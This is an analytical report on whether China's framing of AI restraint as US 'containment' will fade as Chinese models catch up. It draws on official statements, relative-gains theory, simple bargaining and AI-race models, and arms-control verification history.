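# Will China stop calling AI restraint containment as it catches up with the United States?

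## What China has said about limits on AI, and what would count as a change

China and the United States build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since 2023, researchers, companies and politicians have proposed limits on such systems, from safety tests before release to a complete halt to training. Chinese officials and state media have often described outside limits on AI as a way to hold China back. They took this position when Chinese models were well behind American ones. The gap has since shrunk considerably, which raises the question of whether their position will change.

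The question matters because a limit that China refuses would bind only one of the two leading powers, the United States, which would probably not accept it for long. When a group of technologists called for a pause in March 2023, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, objected that it would only benefit China (Fortune, 2023). Commentators at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the same difficulty in a pause that the American developer Anthropic suggested in 2026. They thought it would require both countries to act under the same conditions, with effective verification.

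In this report, *restraint* means any agreed or imposed limit on developing, training or releasing the most capable AI systems, including a pause or a slower pace. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *containment framing* is the claim that proposals for restraint serve to keep China behind the United States. The *development rights* claim is that every state, especially a developing one, is entitled to build and use AI without barriers set by those ahead. The two claims often appear together in Chinese documents, but a government can hold one without the other. If China overtook the United States, it could hardly complain of being kept behind, but it could still speak for the rights of poorer countries. *Frontier parity* means that the best Chinese and American models are about equally capable. Until parity, the *trailing state* is the country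 whose best systems are behind. Whether parity exists depends on the measure used, such as a benchmark score or a lag in months, so a claim of parity means little without a stated measure.

### The original texts, 2023–2024

Chinese officials were using the word "containment" before anyone proposed an AI pause. On 6 March 2023 President Xi Jinping told delegates in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China", according to Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2023), which cited the state news agency Xinhua. Xi was speaking of American policy in general. *Xi decries US-led 'suppression' of China*, an AFP report in the Bangkok Post, connected the remark to technology. It said the United States had tightened sanctions on Chinese chipmakers in the previous months, citing the risk that China's military would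 use their products. So Chinese leaders already had a name for American technology policy, and their concern was access to goods and know-how.

Later that month the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The best-known Chinese rejection came from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology. In the Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023), Zhou put Chinese companies about two years away from GPT-4, called it too early to worry about the risks, and argued that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher at Shanghai Jiaotong University, opposed any halt to technical progress. Neither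 of them accused the signatories of wanting to hold China down. Zhou in fact argued the reverse in a social media post that Jiang, in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*, reported: a moratorium would not hinder China from building its own models. (The same post contained a prediction that some version between GPT-6 and GPT-8 would become conscious.)

Zhou's reasoning was sound. The letter was a poor way to keep China behind, because a ceiling at the level of GPT-4 would have stopped the leading American companies while leaving every Chinese company free to reach that level.

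Other Chinese reactions to the letter were friendlier. In *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*, an opinion piece in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Gong (2023) conceded that the letter was imperfect but said "the spirit in which it is written is correct". Several experts from the mainland and Hong Kong signed it, and the South China Morning Post reported their reasons in *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. One hoped for a better system to coordinate big companies' work on large language models, and another thought AI would outgrow human imagination in only a couple of years.

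*Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, surveyed 566 people across China. Of these, 27% supported the pause and a further 6% wanted to stop all research on large models for six months. About 31% were opposed, and 30% thought a pause would have no effect. The opponents' main reasons did not include containment. They were that large models do more good than harm, that governance and development can go together, that nobody would stop, and that the models were overrated. The percentages deserve little weight because the organisers gathered answers online within days of the letter, and Yi Zeng, the survey's first author, also signed it, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation of Chinese statements by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for a halt to frontier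 development. The absence of the containment argument is more informative, since people who distrusted American motives could have written it down.

China's diplomats did use the containment argument, but not against a pause. The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. In the verbatim record, the Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accuses "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony, building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing the technological development of others. Earlier in the speech, he asked states to ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur and that humankind can "press the pause button at critical moments". The Chinese mission's own English version, which MIRI quotes, has "stop button". Zhang did not explain who would press it, or on whose systems,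 but his request suggests that he did not see every limit on AI as an American attempt to contain China.

Three months later Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), which Chinese officials have cited ever since. Its core principle is that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". On safety, China calls for testing based on levels of risk, asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and supports talks within the United Nations on "an international institution to govern AI".

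As International Business Times pointed out, Xi presented the Initiative on 18 October 2023, one day after the US Commerce Department announced rules to keep more advanced chips, such as Nvidia's A800 and H800, out of China. The new rules almost certainly didn't prompt the Initiative, since officials must have been drafting it for weeks, but its words about coercive measures are obviously aimed at earlier chip controls. The Initiative neither threatens nor proposes a pause.

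Two weeks after that, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on frontier AI safety. This was the first Western-led effort of its kind to include a Chinese vice-minister, according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). In his speech, the vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, repeated the line about equal rights almost word for word and also offered more dialogue on AI safety, as the state broadcaster CGTN (2023) reported. The signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one source of it. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) commits them to shared research and to national policies that may differ from country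 to country. China's signature therefore proves that the containment framing was never a refusal of all safety cooperation, but it does not show whether China would accept restraint, because the declaration sets no limit on what anyone may build.

China kept up both lines in 2024. On 14 May Chinese and American officials met in Geneva for their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI. They discussed risks and governance, and the Chinese side stated its "solemn position on the U.S. restrictions and repression" in AI, in the words of CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Two years later it was still the only such meeting, as Geopolitechs noted in *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

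On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). More than 140 states sponsored it and the United States supported it, after China had co-sponsored an American resolution on trustworthy AI in March. The Chinese resolution covers only civilian uses of AI, and calls for equal opportunities in designing and using it and for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". It omits the Initiative's attack on monopolies and coercive measures, and expresses only mild concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI development. Speaking to reporters the same day, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its help and then condemned its plan to restrict American investment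 in Chinese AI and chips, as Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. Fu used the resolution's wording to argue against export and investment controls, saying that such measures do not foster an inclusive business environment.

In August 2024, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition (Sheehan (2024), *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*).

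### Three objections that sound alike

These statements contain three different objections, and it is easy to run them together because Chinese speakers often do.

Zhou Hongyi and Jin Xianmin objected to restraint itself. They see development as a source of security, which a country gives up when it stops building, whether or not its rivals stop too. Limits that applied equally to rivals would not satisfy someone who thinks this, but evidence that the next generation of systems is dangerous might.

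Strictly speaking, the containment charge is an objection to limits that fall on China and spare the United States. Chip controls are a clear example, since one state imposes them on another. *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* (Ren, 2025) quotes a Global Times editorial that accused Washington of pursuing "AI hegemony through technological blockades" after an American plan to tighten those controls further. A general limit on AI is harder to classify, because a rule that applies equally to both countries can still affect them differently. A ceiling on capability set just above the best existing model would stop the leader first and let the trailing state catch up, whereas a freeze on everyone's stock of advanced chips would make the existing gap permanent. A Chinese negotiator could in good faith welcome the ceiling and call the freeze containment.

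The third objection is to China's exclusion from making the rules, rather than to what the rules say. It underlies China's complaints about small clubs, its insistence on the United Nations, and more recently its founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that Beijing has often been reluctant to endorse commitments from forums outside its preferred frameworks. In September 2024, China did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and refused to endorse a blueprint for military AI that dozens of countries backed at a summit in Seoul. Wang's examples do not establish China's motive. The Council of Europe's convention is about human rights and democracy, which gives Beijing reasons to object to its content, and at a later summit on military AI, in Spain in early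 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign. China did sign at Bletchley, a summit convened by Britain, which also counts against a strict version of the claim.

Of the three objections, catching up with the United States would most directly affect the complaint about unequal restraint, which assumes that other countries are trying to keep China behind. It would also give China a stronger claim to a say in making the rules. It would not answer the objection that stopping is a mistake for everybody.

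### How to recognise a change

Four signs would show that Beijing's position had changed, but not why, since growing fear of the technology could lead to the same behaviour as growing confidence.

Official vocabulary is the easiest sign to observe and the easiest to alter. Warnings about loss of control (AI systems acting against human intentions while people cannot stop or correct them) are not enough to show a change, because Zhang Jun gave one in 2023 in the same speech as the complaint about clubs. Better evidence would be the disappearance of phrases about exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures from their usual places, such as leaders' speeches, foreign ministry papers and Chinese accounts of talks with the Americans. Their absence from a UN resolution would mean little, because China already left them out of one in July 2024 and Fu Cong made the same complaint that day.

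China's acceptance of limits on its own frontier development would be much stronger evidence of a change. China already regulates AI heavily. In April 2023, while Americans were arguing over whether a pause would hand China the lead, Beijing published draft rules that would require companies to submit generative AI for a security assessment before offering it to the public. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the system that grew out of such rules as the most extensive in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models, and judges that it did not dramatically slow innovation. Registration before release comes close to restraint, but the early rules dealt mainly with how AI creates and spreads information online, and developers that complied could train models of any size. A change would be a rule or commitment that delays or stops a Chinese model because of its capabilities,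 or that caps the compute (chips and data-centre capacity) used to train one.

China's texts up to 2024 contain almost nothing on verification, or how each side checks that the other is keeping a bargain. The Initiative asks developers to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace, but does not mention foreign inspectors. The Bletchley signatories encouraged "context-appropriate transparency", which lets each government decide what is appropriate. China's position on verification would help show whether it objects to restraint itself or to unequal restraint. A government that rejects all restraint has no use for inspections, but one worried mainly about unequal restraint needs them to know whether the Americans have stopped.

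China could also change how it links AI limits to chip controls. At the Geneva meeting in 2024, Chinese officials protested against the controls but did not make lifting them a condition for talking about AI risk. Neither government, however, was asking the other to limit anything. In a negotiation over restraint, China might refuse to discuss limits until Washington lifts the controls, or it might seek relief from them as part of a deal. Demanding relief first would keep the containment framing in place, whatever the tone of the speeches. Offering to trade limits on Chinese models for limits on American ones, with chips as one item among several, would be a change from China's 2024 position.

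## The view that catching up will soften the framing

A freeze on AI development would keep a country that is a year behind from catching up, and its officials could fairly call that containment. A country only a few weeks behind would give up very little, and it would also have a position to protect, since it could fall back again if development continued. So if Chinese officials call AI restraint containment because a freeze would lock in China's disadvantage, they should have less reason to do so as the gap closes.

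Catching up would also give China more influence over the terms of a freeze, because a freeze achieves little if a country that can build frontier models stays out.

### Relative gains and a say in the rules

International relations scholars have long made the argument about position. States that worry about *relative gains* may reject a deal that would leave both sides better off if it would help a rival more. In his 1988 essay *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Joseph Grieco argued that scholars who were hopeful about international institutions had misunderstood how the lack of any authority above states discourages cooperation. An AI freeze is a good example of the problem, because it would protect both countries from the same danger but also preserve the leader's lead.

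In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell argued that a state's concern with relative gains depends on the constraints it faces. Earlier writers had treated that concern as a fixed preference. If Powell is right, a change in Beijing's circumstances could be enough to change its position on AI restraint, even if it trusted Washington no more than before.

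Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less among several. Grieco disputed the model's assumptions in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), but both he and Snidal expect relative gains to impede cooperation between two rivals. Frontier AI is close to the two-state case.

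Work on rising powers supports the point about influence, but also shows that China could use its influence in different ways. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) contrasted Mao's China, which opposed nearly every major global institution in the 1960s, with a later China that had enough wealth and military power to demand a greater say. This later China could either support global governance or undermine it. Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2016), in *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?*, tried to explain which it would do by looking at how well China would fare without an agreement and whether others could manage the agreement without China. They argued that a rising power invests in an agreement when its alternatives are poor. When its alternatives are good, it free rides if its support isn't needed, but threatens to withhold that support until it wins concessions if it is indispensable. They used this to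 explain changes in China's policy on North Korea's nuclear programme and on the regulation of international finance.

They did not write about AI, but their argument extends to it easily. If China reached the frontier, any freeze would need its participation. Whether it helped or held out for concessions, most obviously relief from chip controls, would depend on how bad Beijing thought an unrestrained race would be. So China might talk less about containment once it had caught up, but bargain harder.

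Some Chinese scholars already write as though China were a leading AI power. Xiao Qian, vice-dean of the Institute of AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, did so in *Beyond the AI race* (2026), which was prompted by Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Xiao thought the model had reinforced a perception that China was no longer merely catching up, and wrote that the two leading AI powers "share a responsibility to cooperate". A softened position would sound roughly like this. But Xiao had in mind dialogue on safety standards, crisis communication, risk evaluation and confidence-building measures, none of which limits anyone's models.

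Xin Qiang, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, expresses both the hopeful and the suspicious view. In September 2026 he warned that a winner-takes-all approach could leave the major powers without basic coordination and safeguards (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). He added that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". That is the complaint of a country that is behind, and Xin was still making it after China had closed much of the gap.

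### An illustrative model

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates when the argument about position works. It assumes a freeze that both countries keep.

The trailing state now lags by *g* months, and both sides expect a lag of *g′* months if there is no freeze. Each month of lag harms the trailing state by *c* and benefits the leader by the same amount. *R* is the danger that a freeze avoids, measured in the same units and equally bad for both.

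With a freeze, the trailing state bears the cost of its present lag, *cg*. Without one, it bears the cost of the future lag plus the danger, *cg′* + *R*. It accepts the freeze if the first sum is smaller, which means:

*R* > *c*(*g* − *g′*)

The leader enjoys *cg* with a freeze and *cg′* − *R* without one, so it accepts if:

*R* + *c*(*g* − *g′*) > 0

Suppose *R* = 6 and *c* = 1, so each side considers the danger as bad as losing six months of ground. The table shows each side's net gain from a freeze. At parity, "trailing state" means the one that used to be behind. A negative lag is a lead.

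| Lag now (*g*) | Lag expected without a freeze (*g′*) | Trailing state's net gain | Leader's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | −4, refuses | 16, accepts |
| 4 | 2 | 4, accepts | 8, accepts |
| 0 | −8 | −2, refuses | 14, accepts |
| 4 | 12 | 14, accepts | −2, refuses |
| 12 | 12 | 6, accepts | 6, accepts |

Suppose a state would give up at most 6 months of ground against its rival to avoid the danger that a freeze would prevent. If it is 12 months behind and expects to narrow the gap to 2, a freeze would make it forgo 10 months of catching up, so it refuses. If it is 4 months behind and expects to narrow the gap to 2, it would forgo only 2 months, so it accepts. These two cases fit the softening view. But a state that has drawn level and expects to lead by 8 months refuses again, because a freeze would deny it that lead. The leader can also be the obstacle, since a state that is 4 months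 ahead and expects to be 12 ahead would rather take the risk than forgo the extra 8 months.

In both conditions, the present lag matters only as the starting point for the expected change. Even a state a full year behind readily accepts restraint if it has no hope of closing the gap. Catching up shrinks the amount that a trailing state can still hope to gain. A state that expects at best to draw level can recover no more than its present lag, so it has no reason to refuse once that lag is below six months (*R* divided by *c*). The softening view is therefore right only if China expects parity rather than a win.

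Beijing and Washington may also expect different things. Suppose China is 4 months behind, and Beijing expects to lead by 4 months while Washington expects its own lead to grow to 12. Each would then expect a freeze to leave it 8 months worse off, and both would refuse. Such disagreement is plausible. In June 2026, one contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* thought the gap in model capability was widening. Two months later, Xiao wrote about China as a leading AI power.

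The biggest number in the table is the 16 that a leader being caught gains from the freeze. Of that, 10 comes from keeping its lead, which it would gain even if there were no danger at all, so its support for a freeze is poor evidence that it believes in the danger. Chinese critics have noticed this. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that a leader who finds it harder to stay in front will want "everyone else to slow down", according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Ma also predicted that no American company would really slow down, so the freeze Ma expected would bind only the others, while the one in the model binds both sides.

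American sceptics have the same suspicion about China. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, argues that China benefits from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up, because it is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them. The institute also expects Americans to obey any rules and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure its own side does not. If both governments reason like this, a narrower gap will not reassure either of them.

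A concession from one side to the other could rescue some of the failed bargains. Whatever the lag, the two sides' net gains add up to 12, or twice the danger, so wherever one side refuses, the other gains enough to compensate it and still come out ahead. In the first row, the leader could offer the trailing state something worth more than 4 and less than 16, such as access to chips. In the fourth row, the trailing state would have to compensate the leader. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly suggests that a laggard could offer concessions to a leader uninterested in an equal treaty, and argues that even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race might rationally join, given plausible values for the prize and the risk of catastrophe.

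Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the US National Security Council under President Biden, accepts much of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he puts China eight months behind in 2026 and argues that an effective agreement is out of reach while Beijing believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for cheating. He considers letting China catch up as one way to change its mind, but rejects it as a gamble on China's goodwill. He argues that tighter export controls could instead widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, after which Beijing would want talks that placed even modest constraints on American AI. Anthropic makes a similar forecast in its scenarios for 2028, in which successful engagement with China on safety is most likely if the United States has defended its advantage in compute.

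With the numbers above, McGuire is right that China would refuse a freeze at an 8-month lag if it expected to catch up. China would accept one if it expected the lag to grow to 18 months, but the United States would then refuse, since a freeze would mean giving up 10 months of extra lead. Both would accept only once the gap had widened and stopped changing. McGuire's route could therefore work, provided that China gave up hope of recovering and the United States lost interest in extending its lead, though the United States seems unlikely to lose interest when it has just gained 10 months.

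### Whether either side could check

The arithmetic above leaves out cheating, which becomes more tempting as rivals draw level. Near-equals agree easily there because the only choice is between a freeze that holds and no freeze. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost all economically relevant work) or pause, so one can race while the other pauses. When the states are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome unless they consider a loss of control bad enough. A small burst of effort can decide who wins, so each fears that the other will make it.

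Monitoring is supposed to remove that temptation, and countries that are nearly equal need more of it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculated how much time a paused leader would have to respond if a follower six months behind secretly kept developing AI. In the main example, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It loses that source as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research needs only 4.4 months. Deterring this second follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the cost Gan assumes, neither country would find that worthwhile. If the two countries are exactly equal, a secret programme puts the cheater ahead at once. An agreement is then possible only if the cheater would need a long lead to do anything decisive. These figures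 come from a hypothetical scenario, but the mechanism does not depend on them.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. Inspection can also endanger the country being inspected, and this is the main objection to expecting parity to lead to an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why rivals keep arming, because a state could prove its good behaviour by letting inspectors in. But inspections can also show the other side how to attack or outbuild the state that opened up. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no deal is possible, even when both sides would be better off with one. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm, so the problem is not limited to a strong state inspecting a weak one.

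Their history of the years between the world wars is a warning for near-equals. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count. They failed to limit air forces, because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to military ones, and telling the two apart would have required intrusive inspections. Britain refused such inspections. It feared that they would expose how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and that France, a friendly country, would then stop believing British promises of protection.

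A data centre is similar to those aircraft factories. It can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers, and an inspector checking which it does might also learn about training methods, chip supplies or security. If two countries are a few months apart in AI, that knowledge could decide who leads. But the largest data centres are hard to hide, and many belong to private companies. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites with few military secrets nearby. China is a fairly closed society, and they expect more trouble in such societies because inspectors can come across more that the government wants to hide.

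If Beijing turned inspectors away from its data centres, that would not prove that it intended to cheat or rejected all restraint. When Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, American officials took this as proof of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors wanted access to presidential palaces and to the office that ran Saddam's personal security, while the United States was helping people trying to overthrow the regime.

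One reply to Coe and Vaynman is that their argument is about agreements, while "containment" is a way of describing proposals. Chinese officials could stop calling a freeze containment and still refuse inspections on security grounds. Inspections are dangerous however large the gap between rivals, so the danger gives Beijing no special reason to keep the old language after catching up.

The other reply is that, by their own evidence, better methods can make inspection safer. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspections at any time and in any place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American policymakers eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to only one production plant. They also devised a sensor that could show whether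 a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their military was resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and the two sides signed the treaty. Satellites had earlier made the first strategic arms limits (SALT) possible without any inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could also help, by telling each side only whether the other was complying. But both sides would have to trust the monitor, and American intelligence reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. Better sensing looks more promising for AI, since a device that reported only how much computing a site had used for training would do for a data centre what the sensor did for the missile plant. Cheaper monitoring would help near-equals most. In Gan's example, halving its cost cuts the response time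 that an agreement requires from 6.89 months to 3.45. A follower with the leader's compute takes 4.4 months to catch up, so the lower cost makes a pause possible where the original cost ruled it out.

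## The view that the framing will outlast the gap

The softening view assumes that Beijing complains of containment because it is behind. Chinese commentators and Western sceptics agree on little else, but both reject that assumption. Chinese commentators tend to hold a *descriptive version* of the opposing view, in which the framing describes American policy and will end when that policy does. Western sceptics favour an *instrumental version*, in which Beijing keeps the framing because it wins support abroad, strengthens demands for chips and helps it resist limits. Both groups expect the complaint to continue long after Chinese models have caught up. Neither version depends on whether Chinese officials are sincere, since a complaint can be both true and useful.

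### American policy as the cause

Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University, argued in detail for the descriptive version in the Guancha.cn interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). In Cai's account, the first Trump administration restricted particular companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration restricted the means of building frontier models, with controls on advanced chips in 2022 and on high-bandwidth memory in 2024. The second Trump administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American hardware, models and standards. All three treated China as America's most important rival in AI, and Chinese progress has not changed that premise. Cai accepts that Chinese models still trail the best American ones, but the success of Kimi K3 was enough to start talk in Washington of restricting or banning Chinese models.

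If Cai is right, catching up will bring China more pressure. Geopolitechs describes some Chinese observers who think Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming. On that reading, American proposals for restraint will multiply as the gap closes, and their timing will look like proof that the motive is containment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Qi that Americans expect any country that overtakes them to push them down.

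This way of thinking is much older than the AI race. According to the China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, every leader from Deng Xiaoping on has voiced fears that the United States would try to stop China's rise. In January 2014 Xi Jinping told a conference on law enforcement that the balance of power was moving in China's favour, and linked American discomfort to that shift. A leader who thinks this way expects containment to get worse as China gets stronger.

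American evidence supports part of the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a policy that "coalesced around slowing China's progress using chips as a chokepoint". The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reported that some analysts regard the chip controls as a slowdown that only China has to observe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a worldwide slowdown in a September 2026 essay, but in the same essay he recommended measures to "widen America's lead significantly", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Chinese commentators can therefore point to a real motive, but the motive behind chip controls is weak evidence about other proposals, such as the 2023 pause letter, which would have stopped American companies first.

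Several Chinese writers say roughly that if American policy causes the framing, Washington can end it. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, blamed American efforts to block China's technology for "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation" (Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*), and counted geopolitical interference as an AI safety concern in its own right. Three months before writing about China as a leading AI power, Xiao Qian argued that cooperation required "a shift in mindset" in Washington (Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*). In June, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of putting up barriers to cooperation, although the two presidents had agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI.

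The end of containment is harder to define. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, which loosened the controls, but Chinese complaints continued. A defender of the descriptive version can answer that Washington was tightening other measures. That may be true, but if any remaining restriction justifies the framing, no realistic American policy would end it.

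On 30 August 2026, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that before any "substantive" talks, the United States must show that its own AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Washington could meet that condition whether it was ahead of China in AI or behind.

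### Benefits that do not depend on rank

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, describe what Beijing gains from its diplomacy on AI rules in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. The containment framing is one part of that diplomacy. China presents itself to developing countries as a provider of public goods and offers them rules along with data centres, models and training. A country that adopts Chinese-style rules gives Chinese companies an advantage, because their products already comply. An American company has to build a separate version, stay out, or accept censorship.

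Wong and Fedasiuk think China benefits abroad even if its engagement is "more performative than substantive". China does not need to be behind to do this, and better models would make what it offers easier to sell. Wong and Fedasiuk cite 505 Chinese proposals to the two main international standards bodies in 2025, and more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries since 2017. They also mention a debate over whether the number of proposals reflects skill or a drive for volume. The figures show a great deal of activity, but they do not show that the diplomacy works or that poorer countries care about the containment framing.

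The clearest example of the framing in a negotiation is the Geneva meeting of May 2024. *MAD problem* (The Economist, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who say that Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. The United States had sent technical experts and China had sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. China's public account records a protest against the controls but no such condition. If the anonymous account is right, Beijing was already demanding relief first in 2024, and it took a harder starting position than its published statements suggest. It would then have used the complaint about chips both to press for access and to prevent a discussion of limits from starting.

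Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that China voices concern about AI safety "to make the Americans look bad". Dodge and Hochberg (2026) are even harsher in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, predicting that China will join AI arms control only as far as its leaders expect a comparative advantage from it. They see WAICO as an attempt by China, a fast follower, to bring technology to itself and its allies while new rules delay the leader.

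That part of their argument would weaken if China caught up, because it would no longer have a front-runner to slow down. Their other argument, that China would cheat while Americans obeyed the rules, does not depend on which country is ahead. They also believe that Beijing wants arms control, which seems to conflict with the idea that it uses the containment framing to fend off limits. Both can be true only if Beijing wants limits that bind others but not itself.

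The instrumental version can explain almost any Chinese statement, since Beijing could be denouncing a limit to deflect pressure or proposing one to court the developing world. A change in American policy would be a better test. If Washington dropped the chip controls and stopped trying to exclude Chinese models, the descriptive version predicts that the framing would fade, while the instrumental version predicts that Beijing would find new grounds for it. Both versions would be wrong if the controls stayed, Chinese models caught up with American ones, and the framing disappeared anyway.

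### Why a narrow gap can sharpen the race

When rivals are nearly equal, the temptation to race also affects how carefully they build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, contains the best-known model of this effect.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

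A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to take as many precautions as it can without losing. If it wins with safety *s*, the follower can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff would be that same number. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

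*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or more simply, *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

So in equilibrium the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is higher than that.

The table applies this to two teams with an enmity of 0.5. The leader's capability is 1 in both cases.

| Follower's capability | Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety (Δ/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |

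The leader in the second row should not choose a safety level of 0.8, because the follower could then win with a level just under 0.75. Winning that way is worth 0.75 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.4. The leader would then reduce its precautions to get back in front, the follower would reduce its own in response, and this would continue until the leader reached 0.1. If the two are exactly level and there is any enmity between them, the leader takes no precautions.

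Enmity matters as much as the gap. If enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the leader in the second row could raise its safety from 0.1 to 0.5.

The race is also more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. If two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, again with an enmity of 0.5, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give an average chance of disaster of about 42% when both teams know both capabilities, and zero when neither knows even its own. The United States and China are closer to full knowledge, because anyone can compare their released models on public benchmarks.

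Several of the assumptions fit states badly:

- The race has one winner and happens once. Chinese experts tend to see AI as a source of economic growth, "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon" in The Economist's phrase, and a country can profit from that without being first.
- Capabilities are fixed and independent. In reality Chinese developers learn from American models and papers, so the follower's capability depends partly on the leader's.
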